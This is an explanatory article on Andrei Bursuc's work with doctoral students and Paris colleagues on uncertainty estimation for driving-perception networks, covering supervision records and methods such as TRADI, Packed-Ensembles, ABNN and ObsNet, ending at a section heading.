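# Andrei Bursuc's work with doctoral students and the Paris research group on uncertainty in neural networks

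## The people, their supervisors and the problem they share

Andrei Bursuc is a computer vision researcher in Paris and deputy scientific director of valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the French car-parts supplier Valeo. He is also a research associate at Inria, France's national institute for digital science, in a team that works on perception for assisted and autonomous driving. He earned an engineering degree in Bucharest in 2009 and a doctorate in Paris in 2012, with a thesis on searching video by its content. Before joining Valeo, he held two postdoctoral posts at Inria and a research job at Safran Tech, the research centre of an aerospace group. AI-Pulse's conference biography, *Andrei Bursuc* (2025), lists his main subjects as the reliability of neural networks, learning with limited supervision, and perception that combines several sensors.

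Doctoral students co-wrote much of this work. Between them, five of these students, Xuanlong Yu, Olivier Laurent, Victor Besnier, Corentin Sautier and Antonin Vobecky, co-wrote 18 of the papers on Bursuc's list of selected publications. The papers vary in subject, but many are motivated by the practical concern that a neural network in a car can be wrong and give no sign of it.

The network that processes images from a car's front camera often does semantic segmentation, which means assigning a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. For each pixel it outputs a probability for every class, and the driving software acts on the most probable one. Suppose the network mistakes a pedestrian for part of a wall. If it gives "wall" a probability of 55%, the software can treat the prediction as doubtful and slow the car down or check against its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with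 laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. At 99% the mistake looks like a correct answer, so nothing triggers these precautions.

In the introductory slides of a conference tutorial, *A Bayesian Odyssey in Uncertainty*, Bursuc (2024) listed several failings of vision models, including high confidence in wrong predictions. These models make many errors even in controlled tests, and many more when conditions differ from those in the training data. One reason is that a network can only really handle the situations its dataset covers, and datasets contain few examples of unusual poses, dangerous scenes or blocked sensors. Bursuc asked whether bigger models would fix this or just be overconfident too, and how anyone would find the missing cases in order to collect more data.

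His answer was uncertainty estimation, which means computing a measure of how far each prediction can be trusted. This measure can help a car avoid mistakes and help engineers choose which difficult images to label next. The need remained in 2025, when Lafage, Laurent and colleagues wrote in *Torch-Uncertainty* that networks often quantify their own uncertainty poorly and that this limits their use in critical industrial applications.

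### Who supervised whom

Two academics outside Valeo, Gianni Franchi and Emanuel Aldea, are important to this work. Franchi received a doctorate from Mines de Paris in 2016 and, according to Franchi's CV, was a postdoctoral researcher at Paris-Sud University, now part of Université Paris-Saclay, from January 2019 to February 2020. Aldea, Isabelle Bloch and Séverine Dubuisson supervised that post. Franchi then moved to ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, where he is now a professor. He also leads a group on trustworthy AI at AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. Aldea teaches at Université Paris-Saclay and works in its SATIE laboratory.

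Bursuc and Franchi first wrote papers together in 2020, with the three supervisors of that postdoctoral post as co-authors. The collaboration therefore began among established researchers. The students Yu and Laurent, who started their doctorates in 2020 and 2022, then joined it. It is less clear how Bursuc and Franchi met. Both had worked at Safran Tech, Franchi only in September 2018, but there is no evidence that they overlapped there.

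In France a university awards the doctorate, and an academic directs the thesis. A company can take part through a CIFRE contract, under which it employs the student for three years with a state subsidy and usually provides a co-supervisor. In an ordinary case reported by Université Gustave Eiffel (2025), Dominique Gruyer directed Alexandre Jacquemart's thesis, and Mokrane Hadj-Bachir, of the company ESI-Group, co-supervised it with Sio-Song Ieng. Other researchers at the company may work with the student and sign the papers without having a formal role in the doctorate, so a shared paper is good evidence that a researcher worked with a student but not that the researcher supervised the thesis.

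The table therefore keeps the two apart. A formal supervisor is someone named as director, co-director or co-supervisor in the thesis, by the university or by the people concerned. The paper counts are minimums because they come from Bursuc's selected list, which stops in 2025.

| Student | Institution | Thesis subject | Dates | Formal supervisors | Papers with Bursuc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuanlong Yu | Université Paris-Saclay, with ENSTA Paris | Uncertainty quantification for vision regression tasks | 2020–2023; defence on 11 December 2023 | Emanuel Aldea, Gianni Franchi | 2 |
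| Olivier Laurent | Université Paris-Saclay and ENSTA Paris | Uncertainty and deep learning | 2022–2025; defence unconfirmed | Adrien Chan Hon Tong, Emanuel Aldea, Gianni Franchi | 3 |
| Victor Besnier | École des Ponts, with Valeo | Safety of autonomous systems using machine learning | 2019–2022; degree in November 2022 | David Picard, Alexandre Briot | 3 |
| Corentin Sautier | École des Ponts, with valeo.ai | Self-supervised learning for lidar point clouds | From 2022 | Vincent Lepetit, with Gilles Puy, Alexandre Boulch and Renaud Marlet | 3 |
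| Antonin Vobecky | Czech Technical University in Prague, with valeo.ai | Weakly supervised learning for visual recognition | 2019–2025 (expected); defence unconfirmed | Josef Sivic, with Patrick Pérez and David Hurych | 7 |

Bursuc has no formal role in any of the five doctorates, as far as these records show. Yu's is the best documented. ENS Paris-Saclay's announcement of the defence, *Soutenance de thèse de Xuanlong YU* (2023), names Aldea as supervisor and Franchi as co-supervisor, and Bursuc was not on the jury. According to Franchi, he and Aldea shared the supervision equally. The publications are consistent with this. Yu was first author of three method papers on regression (predicting a quantity, such as the distance to an object, instead of a class), all co-written with Franchi and Aldea but not Bursuc. In the two papers that Yu and Bursuc share, Franchi is first author and Yu second.

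Laurent had three supervisors. Franchi lists their shares of the supervision as 34% for Chan Hon Tong and 33% each for Aldea and himself. Laurent led one of the three papers with Bursuc and was second author of the other two. Some of the doctoral work did not involve Valeo. When Laurent presented a study of network weights at a seminar in October 2024, L2S's *UQSay #75* (2024) credited it to Laurent, Aldea and Franchi alone. It is unclear whether Laurent has defended the thesis. In April 2026 Franchi's website still listed Laurent as a current student, with the dates 2022–2025, but it also listed three other students with the same dates, so the page may have been out of date.

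Besnier's case shows that a raw count of papers can mean little. Besnier names Picard, an academic at École des Ponts, and Briot, of Valeo, as advisors, and dates the degree to November 2022. Of the three papers shared with Bursuc, only the one from 2021, on detecting unknown objects, clearly belongs to the doctorate. The 2020 paper, on training with generated images, matches the subject of an internship Besnier did at valeo.ai in 2019, and both internship advisors co-wrote it. The third appeared in 2025, when Besnier was already a research scientist at valeo.ai's Prague office, and has more than a dozen authors.

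Sautier is the only one of the five students whom Bursuc formally supervised, and that was before the doctorate. In 2021 Sautier was an intern at valeo.ai, working on self-supervised learning, which trains a network on a task built from the data itself, without human labels. Bursuc co-supervised the internship with Puy, Marlet, Boulch and Spyros Gidaris. Sautier then spent a year as a research scientist and began the doctorate in 2022. Sautier's one first-author paper with Bursuc appeared at a conference that year, so the work must have been done largely during the internship and the months after it. Bursuc stopped supervising Sautier when the doctorate started but remained a co-author.

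Vobecky comes closest to being Bursuc's student without formally being one. Vobecky lists Sivic, Pérez and Hurych as supervisors; Pérez was then at valeo.ai and has since moved to the Paris laboratory Kyutai. A longer version of Vobecky's CV lists visits to valeo.ai every year from 2021 to 2024, "working with Andrei Bursuc, Oriane Siméoni and Spyros Gidaris". This arrangement led to seven papers by Vobecky and Bursuc, more than twice as many as Bursuc wrote with any of the other four students, although one of the seven is the journal version of another. Bursuc had been a postdoctoral researcher with Sivic at Inria before Sivic supervised Vobecky. The only end date available for the doctorate is the "2025 expected" on Vobecky's résumé.

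Elsewhere, Bursuc has co-supervised two doctoral students, Mohammad Fahes and Antonios Tragoudaras, with Raoul de Charette of Inria and Tuan-Hung Vu of valeo.ai. Pérez is a fourth supervisor for Fahes. Bursuc has written four papers with Fahes, fewer than with Vobecky, whom he never formally supervised. He has also co-supervised several interns besides Sautier. One of them, Sophia Sirko-Galouchenko, interned in 2023 and then began a CIFRE doctorate at valeo.ai under Nicolas Thome, a professor in Paris. Bursuc formally co-supervised Sirko-Galouchenko and Sautier only as interns, but he continued to write papers with them afterwards.

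### What a network can be unsure about

In its papers, the group classifies uncertainty by its source. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. In street scenes, Bursuc explains, it often arises between classes that look alike, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a person on a scooter, or a road and a pavement. It also appears at the edges of objects and for anything far away, which the sensor captures in only a few pixels. Sometimes even experts disagree about the right label, as in Bursuc's example of a set of lung scans that several graders annotated differently. The future can also be uncertain, as when a car approaching a junction could still turn either way. Collecting more images of the same kind does not remove data uncertainty, but a better camera might, which is one reason some researchers dispute calling it irreducible.

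Knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned. A network trained only on people standing and walking may fail on a crouching person, even though "person" is one of its classes. Adding relevant training data reduces this uncertainty, though never to zero.

The extreme case is an input or object that is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the training data. A sofa lying on a motorway is OOD for a network whose training classes include no furniture. The network must still divide 100% of the probability among the classes it has, so it will label the sofa as one of them. Bursuc distinguishes such new objects from milder changes between training and use. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the link between input and label stays the same, so a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. In label shift, the classes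 look the same but their frequency changes, as when a network trained in suburbs, where bicycles are rare, is used in a city where they are common.

Knowing which source dominates is useful because the remedies differ. When data uncertainty is high, Bursuc suggests falling back on another sensor or a human. High knowledge uncertainty is a reason to gather new training data, and it may be a sign that the surroundings have changed. If the goal is only to catch failures, the total of the two is the measure to use.

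Calibration, a separate matter, is the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a network makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, about 900 should be right; if only 700 are, the network is overconfident. Calibration is of limited use because it describes an average over many predictions. A network that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong. In a car, the network's confidence needs to be accurate on average and also to drop where the network is wrong.

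### Splitting the total in two

An ordinary network gives one set of probabilities per prediction, which cannot show whether a 50/50 answer comes from a blurred figure in the image or from a gap in the training data. To separate the two, researchers compare several networks that fit the training data about equally well. The networks should all give probabilities near 50/50 when the image is ambiguous, but their answers can differ when the training data didn't cover that kind of image.

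There are two standard ways to get such a set. A Deep Ensemble consists of several networks trained separately. Their predictions are averaged, and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of one fixed value for each. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a set of weights, given the training data, proportional to how well those weights explain the data multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. Each draw from this distribution is a complete network. Five separate networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and a Bayesian network that stores a mean and a spread for each weight has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. Computing the exact distribution is infeasible for networks of any useful size.

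With n networks in hand, the split needs only entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For class probabilities p it is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes and counted in bits. Certainty has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. If p₁ to pₙ are the predictions of the n networks for the same input, the formula in Bursuc's slides is:

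**knowledge uncertainty = H((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n) − (H(p₁) + … + H(pₙ))/n**

The first term, the entropy of the averaged prediction, represents total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the individual predictions, represents data uncertainty. The difference between them is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the predictions. Statisticians call this difference the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much one would learn about which weights are right from seeing the true label.

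Two networks that must choose between pedestrian and cyclist are enough to see it work:

| Network A (pedestrian/cyclist) | Network B (pedestrian/cyclist) | Average | Total (bits) | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 90/10 | 60/40 | 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

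In the first row both networks' predictions are uncertain, so the total is 1 bit and all of it is data uncertainty. The second row has the same averaged prediction and the same total, but each network is nearly certain by itself, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 bits are knowledge uncertainty. The average alone is not enough to tell these two cases apart. In the third row both networks give pedestrian the higher probability, and most of the uncertainty is data uncertainty.

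In the last row, if the figure is a cyclist, both networks are confidently wrong, yet the formula yields almost no doubt of either kind. The formula measures disagreement, so it can catch an error only when the networks err differently. Networks with the same architecture and training data may well make the same errors.

Bursuc calls the two sources "idealized". In real data they mix, and the second term of the formula is a fair estimate of data uncertainty only if each network has enough capacity, training and data. Many networks give a poor estimate because they are overconfident. Suppose a distant figure is impossible to make out, so the correct probability is 50/50, but two overconfident networks assign 99% probability to opposite answers. The formula then attributes 0.92 bits to knowledge uncertainty. An engineer who trusted that number would collect more training images, even though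 only a better view of the figure could remove the uncertainty.

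## 2019 to 2024: cheaper uncertainty estimates with ENSTA Paris and Paris-Saclay

Deep Ensembles give some of the best uncertainty estimates available, but the time and memory they need grow in proportion to the number of networks. Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification*, measured this on a network that segments street scenes. On a desktop graphics card, one network took 0.21 seconds and about 2 GB of memory per image, and an ensemble of four took 0.84 seconds and about 8 GB. Before the result is ready, a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres with one network and 12 metres with the ensemble. In a later comparison of methods for object detection, *GroupEnsemble* (2026) found Deep Ensembles the best calibrated but still called them impractical for driving.

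Between 2019 and 2024, Franchi, Bursuc and their co-authors published five methods that aim to produce similar uncertainty estimates with less computation. Some reduce the computation needed for training, and others reduce the computation needed for prediction, which matters more in a car.

Two measures recur in these papers. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that a network flags as OOD when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Most of the scores come from networks and test sets that are now old, so the comparisons within each experiment are more informative than the absolute numbers.

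### TRADI and LP-BNN: distributions over the weights

The first method tries to get an ensemble out of a single training run. Training adjusts every weight thousands of times, and engineers normally keep only the final values. Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2019), in *TRADI*, used the whole path. They assumed that each weight follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance change during training. To estimate both, they used a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position on radar. For the mean μ of a weight w at training step t, the equations are:

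**μ(t) = μ(t−1) − η g(t) + noise**

**w(t) = μ(t) + noise**

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with the weight, and η is the step size. The filter predicts the new mean with the first equation, then corrects it with the weight's actual value. It tracks the variance with a similar pair of equations.

After training, TRADI typically draws 20 complete sets of weights from these distributions and averages the predictions of the resulting networks. Weights also vary together, but a network with millions of weights has too many pairs to record how each pair does so. TRADI approximates this by treating weights in the same layer as varying together if their values are similar.

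TRADI, presented at the ECCV conference in 2020, tests its method on street scenes containing objects absent from the training data. On StreetHazards, which has synthetic scenes, training took under 16 hours, compared with 13 for a single network and 132 for the Deep Ensemble. TRADI's false-alarm rate was 25.3%, almost the same as the ensemble's 25.4% and slightly better than the single network's 26.9%. On BDD-Anomaly, which has real scenes with motorcycles and trains as the unknown objects, the ensemble's rate was lower, at 25.0% compared with TRADI's 26.9%.

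TRADI is no faster than the Deep Ensemble at prediction time, because every sampled network still has to process the image. Both took 0.84 seconds in the 2020 measurements. The first tests, in which TRADI did better than a single network, used a segmentation network that combines predictions at several scales, which can hide the contribution of an uncertainty method. When Franchi and colleagues switched to a different network, TRADI's false-alarm rate on StreetHazards was 38.3%, worse than the 35.7% from a single network's ordinary confidence.

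That second paper, whose journal version appeared in 2024, introduced LP-BNN (latent-posterior Bayesian neural network). LP-BNN builds on BatchEnsemble, an earlier method by other researchers in which all members of an ensemble share one matrix of weights per layer. For each layer, each member has two short lists of numbers, r and s, and multiplies the shared weight in row a and column b by r_a × s_b. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers.

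LP-BNN makes the list r random. In every layer, a small variational autoencoder learns to compress r into a distribution over a few numbers and rebuild it from a sample. For each prediction, the network draws a new sample and decodes it into a new r. Because a few numbers determine the whole list, the weights vary together, whereas most Bayesian neural networks treat every weight as independent.

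With four members, LP-BNN took 1.33 times as long to train as one network and 2.7 times as long to make a prediction; the Deep Ensemble took four times as long for both. The researchers also trained LP-BNN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. Its false-alarm rate was 10.3%, between the ensemble's 7.1% and the single network's 11.5%. On images with artificial noise and blur, LP-BNN was better calibrated than the ensemble, with a calibration error of 12.0% against 14.1%. However, its accuracy on clean images was 95.0%, below the single network's 96.3%.

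*Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) tested LP-BNN on CIFAR-10 again with the same type of network and reported worse results than in 2020. LP-BNN's false-alarm rate was 29.5%, against 20.4% for a single network and 12.5% for a Deep Ensemble. Training took 23.3 hours, longer than the 16.6 hours for four separate networks. Differences in the training set-up may explain part of the change.

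Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) also raised doubts about BatchEnsemble, the method LP-BNN builds on. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, they found that its members barely disagree. On OOD images their disagreement score was 0.010, against 0.277 for a Deep Ensemble, and BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration were close to those of a single network. They used a smaller network and shorter training than BatchEnsemble's inventors, and they did not test LP-BNN. The 2020 paper had already noted that BatchEnsemble's predictions varied too little, and LP-BNN's random sampling may restore some of the missing diversity.

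### LDU: one pass and learned prototypes

TRADI and LP-BNN both need several predictions per image. *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced LDU, a method intended to estimate uncertainty from a single prediction. Yu was joint first author. LDU examines an image's features, the numbers that the network's last layer uses to pick a class. An unfamiliar object should have unusual features, but an ordinary network may give a sofa almost the same features as a road, a problem known as feature collapse.

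Earlier one-pass methods guard against it with a rule that ties distances between features to distances between images, so two very different images must have very different features. On MUAD, a synthetic driving dataset, this rule cut the segmentation score from 68.9% to 54.0%.

LDU drops the rule and adds a layer of prototypes, reference vectors that training adjusts along with the weights. The layer computes the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the image's features and each prototype. One part of the network uses these similarities to predict the class, and another uses them to predict how large the network's error will be. Extra terms in the training objective push the prototypes apart and penalize features that match only one of them.

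For segmentation, LDU took 14 milliseconds per image, the same as a single network, while the Deep Ensemble took 56. On MUAD scenes with unknown objects, LDU had a false-alarm rate of 35.5%, better than the ensemble's 37.6% and the single network's 39.4%. On BDD-Anomaly, the ensemble had a lower rate than LDU, 25.0% against 26.2%. LDU also works for regression. In tests on estimating distances from a single camera, its uncertainty scores ranked the errors as well as the ensemble's did.

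LDU and the ensemble were both poorly calibrated on MUAD images with unknown objects and severe weather, each with a calibration error of about 42%.

LDU makes only a single pass, so it has no multiple predictions to compare, and the entropy formula for separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty does not apply. Its error predictor learns from mistakes on training images, and the authors warn that it may pick up mostly data uncertainty. They proposed extra training on artificial outliers but tried it only on a toy problem. They also acknowledge that LDU has no theoretical guarantee that its uncertainty estimates are correct. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) shares LDU's design of comparing features with trainable prototypes in a hidden layer.

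### Packed-Ensembles: several small networks in one

In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), joint first authors Laurent and Lafage and their colleagues returned to using independent networks, but made them small enough to fit inside a single network. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023.

The method relies on grouped convolutions. Each layer of an image network produces a stack of maps, called channels, that record where certain patterns occur. An ordinary convolution computes each output channel from all the input channels, while a grouped convolution splits the channels into groups and computes each output channel from only one group. With four groups, each output channel needs a quarter as many weights.

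Packed-Ensembles keeps the groups separate from the first layer to the last, so each group is an independent network. A graphics card can run all of them in one pass. The method then averages their predictions, as a Deep Ensemble does.

Three settings control the size. M is the number of members. Splitting a network among them leaves each with few channels, so α widens the whole network before the split. The third setting, γ, divides each member's channels into further groups to reduce the number of weights.

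Consider a layer with C_in input channels, C_out output channels and filters of k × k pixels. In a single network it has k² × C_in × C_out weights. In a packed network, each member has αC_in/M inputs and αC_out/M outputs, and the extra groups divide its weights by γ. For all M members together, the number of weights is:

**M × (αC_in/M) × (αC_out/M) × k²/γ = [α²/(Mγ)] × k² × C_in × C_out**

The packed layer is therefore α²/(Mγ) times the size of the original. With M = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, this ratio is 4/4 = 1, so four members together are the same size as one network. For example, a layer with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and 3 × 3 filters has 589,824 weights. Doubling the width and splitting it four ways gives each member 128 inputs, 128 outputs and 147,456 weights, for a total of 589,824. Setting γ = 2 halves the total. Setting α = 4 instead makes every member as wide as the original, and the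 result is as large as a Deep Ensemble.

The formula is only approximate for whole networks. With α = γ = 2, it predicts half as many weights as the original, but a packed ResNet-50, a common image network, had 62% as many on CIFAR-10. One reason is that some layers don't use the extra groups.

They compared four-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50. Each cell lists results for the single network, Packed-Ensembles and the Deep Ensemble, in that order.

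| Data and network | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.1 / 95.9 / 96.0 | 3.1 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 23.6 / 14.4 / 15.5 | 23.5 / 14.6 / 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 76.4 / 78.2 | 9.3 / 4.1 / 1.8 | 55.0 / 57.1 / 50.5 | 11.2 / 8.3 / 44.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3 / 81.2 / 80.9 | 8.9 / 2.0 / 2.6 | 57.6 / 56.5 / 52.5 | 23.7 / 15.6 / 94.8 |
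| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.8 / 77.9 / 79.2 | 12.1 / 18.0 / 23.3 | 68.6 / 43.7 / 62.1 | 25.6 / 59.1 / 102.4 |

With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Packed-Ensembles came close to Deep Ensembles in accuracy and calibration with about a sixth of the weights. Its results were less consistent in detecting out-of-distribution inputs. On CIFAR-100, it detected them about as poorly as a single network did, and slightly worse when both used ResNet-18. The researchers think ResNet-18 is too small to divide for a task with 100 classes.

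On ImageNet they needed α = 3, which made the packed network 2.3 times the size of a single one. It was far better than either alternative at detecting out-of-distribution images, but its accuracy was barely higher than the single network's and its calibration was worse. The Deep Ensemble's calibration was worse still, so the extra computation it requires does not always improve calibration.

Two further experiments examined why packing works. In the first, all members started with the same weights and saw the same batches of images. They stayed identical as long as the arithmetic was fully repeatable. With the tiny rounding differences that normally occur on a graphics card, they diverged almost as much as members with different starting weights. The second experiment used ResNeXt-50, a network of similar size that uses grouped convolutions but lets the groups mix. It reached 90.4% accuracy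 on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for the packed network, which suggests that the benefit comes from keeping the members separate.

With α = 2 and γ = 1, the packed ResNet-50 was the same size as the single network but slower. It processed 1,381 images per second, against 3,709 for the single network and 1,001 for the Deep Ensemble, and it trained more slowly than the ensemble. With 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, it processed 3,406 images per second, about 60% of the single network's speed at that precision and twice the ensemble's, and it trained faster than the ensemble. According to the paper, existing software runs grouped convolutions more slowly than it could in theory.

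The experiments covered image classification and small regression problems but not street-scene segmentation, and the paper said the method was not ready for safety-critical systems. The method also requires training from scratch, which became a bigger drawback as engineers turned to large pre-trained transformers, a type of network that uses components called attention heads to relate different parts of its input. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025), which Franchi co-wrote but Bursuc did not, points out that Packed-Ensembles and similar methods still need full pre-training, which takes a lot of computation for networks of that size. It also notes that packing reduces the capacity of each ensemble member.

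The method remains in use as a baseline and a programming technique. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) compares a new ensemble method with Packed-Ensembles, using the scores from Laurent's paper. *TabPack* (2026) applies the idea to networks for tables of data. It stacks 64 small networks and runs them together, which is far faster than running them one by one. Each network keeps its full size, whereas Packed-Ensembles divides one network's capacity among its members.

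### Make Me a BNN: starting from a trained network

*Make Me a BNN*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2024, avoids training from scratch. Franchi and Laurent were joint first authors. Their method, ABNN, converts an already trained network into a Bayesian one by changing its normalisation layers. These layers, which most modern networks have, shift and rescale the signals passing through so that they stay in a stable range. Each then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. ABNN adds a random number ε to this step, drawn afresh from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

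**output = scale × (1 + ε) × normalised signal + shift**

Each draw gives a slightly different network. A short round of further training adjusts only the scales and shifts. Franchi and colleagues usually trained three or four copies this way. To make the copies differ, they gave randomly chosen classes extra importance in each copy's training. At prediction time, ABNN runs every copy with several random draws and averages the results.

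Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ABNN took 2.0 hours, compared with 1.7 for a single network and 6.8 for a Deep Ensemble. ABNN's false-alarm rate was 15.1%, close to the ensemble's 15.5% and below the single network's 23.6%. For an ImageNet transformer, ABNN had a lower false-alarm rate than the ensemble (55.1% against 60.3%) and a lower calibration error (4.3% against 13.5%).

ABNN's results on driving scenes were mixed. On StreetHazards its false-alarm rate was 32.0%, between the ensemble's 30.3% and the single network's 35.7%. On BDD-Anomaly its false-alarm rate was slightly higher than the single network's (29.0% against 28.8%), but its calibration error was lower (14.0% against 17.7%) and it segmented the scenes slightly better. On MUAD it cut the false-alarm rate from 39.4% to 21.7%, but it did slightly worse than the single network on another OOD measure that gives more weight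 to finding rare unknown pixels.

ABNN saves training time and storage, but it still needs several passes for each prediction, which limits its use in a car. Its copies are less diverse than separately trained networks, and its results varied five times as much between runs as those of a single network. With a wider network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.7%.

Gabetni and colleagues later combined a pre-trained starting point with prediction in a single pass. Their method, Hydra Ensembles, copies a trained transformer several times, removes different attention heads from each copy, and merges the copies into one network with grouped layers like those in Packed-Ensembles. They report uncertainty estimates that match or beat a Deep Ensemble's, at close to the speed of one network. They also found that the choice of heads matters, because common ways of removing them preserve accuracy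 but can damage calibration.

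## 2021 to 2025: detecting unknown objects and learning without labels, with Besnier, Sautier and Vobecky

The methods developed with ENSTA Paris and Paris-Saclay estimate uncertainty using the network that makes the predictions, or variants of it. In doctoral work, Besnier left that network unchanged and trained a second one to predict where the first makes errors.

Other researchers had already built such error predictors, but a well-trained network makes few mistakes on its training images, so the predictors had few failures to learn from. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by causing failures on purpose. The method, ObsNet, appeared at the ICCV conference, and Besnier's two doctoral advisors were co-authors.

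### ObsNet: predicting another network's errors

ObsNet takes the camera image and the segmentation network's internal activations, and outputs, for every pixel, the probability that the predicted class is wrong. Besnier and colleagues developed it largely on CamVid OOD, a set of street photographs into which they pasted animals such as bears and zebras. Four principles guided the design:

- **Keep error detection separate from segmentation.** They froze the segmentation network, so its accuracy could not change. When they trained that network itself on perturbed images instead, its segmentation score on CamVid OOD fell from 49.6% to 41.6%. (For each class, this score divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes.)
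- **Use the whole network, not just its output.** ObsNet has the same architecture as the segmentation network and receives activations from several of its layers. Without these activations, an early version's false-alarm rate rose from 54.2% to 81.3%.
- **Create failures to learn from.** During training, small changes to the image push the segmentation network into errors. This gives ObsNet as many examples of wrong predictions as it needs.
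- **Keep those failures local.** Each change affects only a patch of random shape and position, because an unknown object also fills only part of a scene.

The changes are adversarial perturbations, which shift each pixel value slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error:

**perturbed image = image + ε × sign(gradient) × mask**

The gradient gives that direction, ε sets the size of the shift, and the mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The paper magnifies the shifts 25 times to make them visible.

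A barely altered patch of road looks nothing like a bear, but both may produce unusual activations inside the segmentation network and lead it to predict a wrong class. Besnier and colleagues consider this likely, and their main evidence is that training on the patches works. On CamVid OOD, perturbing random patches cut ObsNet's false-alarm rate from 54.2% to 44.6%, while perturbing the whole image left it above 50%. The patches helped much less on BDD-Anomaly, where the rate fell from 62.4% to 60.3%.

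They compared ObsNet with ten other methods on CamVid OOD, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. The table gives the false-alarm rates (%) for ObsNet and four of the others. Among these, ConfidNet is an earlier error predictor, and MC Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results.

| Method | Passes per image | CamVid OOD | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
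| Single network's confidence | 1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| ConfidNet | 1, plus a small network | 60.9 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| Deep Ensemble of three | 3 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 60.3 |
| MC Dropout | 50 | 49.3 | 45.7 | 61.1 |
| ObsNet | equivalent of 2 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 60.3 |

These rates cannot be compared with those for TRADI or ABNN, because the pixels to detect here include ordinary segmentation errors as well as unknown objects. None of the other six methods had a lower rate than ObsNet on any of the three datasets, but the Deep Ensemble tied with it on BDD-Anomaly, the only one with real unknown objects in real scenes. With a newer segmentation network on the same data, ObsNet's rate was 58.8%, against 60.3% for that network's ordinary confidence, which requires no extra computation. Simply rescaling the confidence also gave better calibration than ObsNet on all three datasets.

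ObsNet ran 21 times faster than MC Dropout. It saved much less over the ensemble, about one forward pass in three. Besnier and colleagues acknowledge that a second network as large as the first is not ideal for real-time use.

ObsNet also gives high error probabilities at the edges of ordinary objects and for small, distant ones, where segmentation often fails. This makes it a good general error detector, but its output doesn't show clearly where an unknown object begins and ends. In the workshop paper *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2022) added a detector that finds objects without naming their class. They used its detections to filter ObsNet's pixel scores and combine them into one anomaly score per object. They report that this separates known from unknown objects on three datasets. An object that the detector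 misses gets no score of its own.

*Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) trained ObsNet on generated images containing outliers instead of on perturbed patches. This lowered the false-alarm rate from 15.8% to 14.8% on StreetHazards and from 21.7% to 14.5% on BDD-Anomaly. In the same tests on BDD-Anomaly, ObsNet had a lower false-alarm rate without perturbed patches (19.5%) than with them, which casts some doubt on how well the patches imitate real unknown objects.

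Other researchers moved from pixels to whole objects. *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation* (2023) uses Mask2Former, a network that predicts a mask for each region instead of classifying each pixel separately, to find outliers. *Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) introduced a benchmark and a network for marking each unknown object separately. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026), which cites ObsNet, presents a method that needs no training and instead uses a large pre-trained model and distances estimated from a single camera.

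### Why learning without labels matters for reliability

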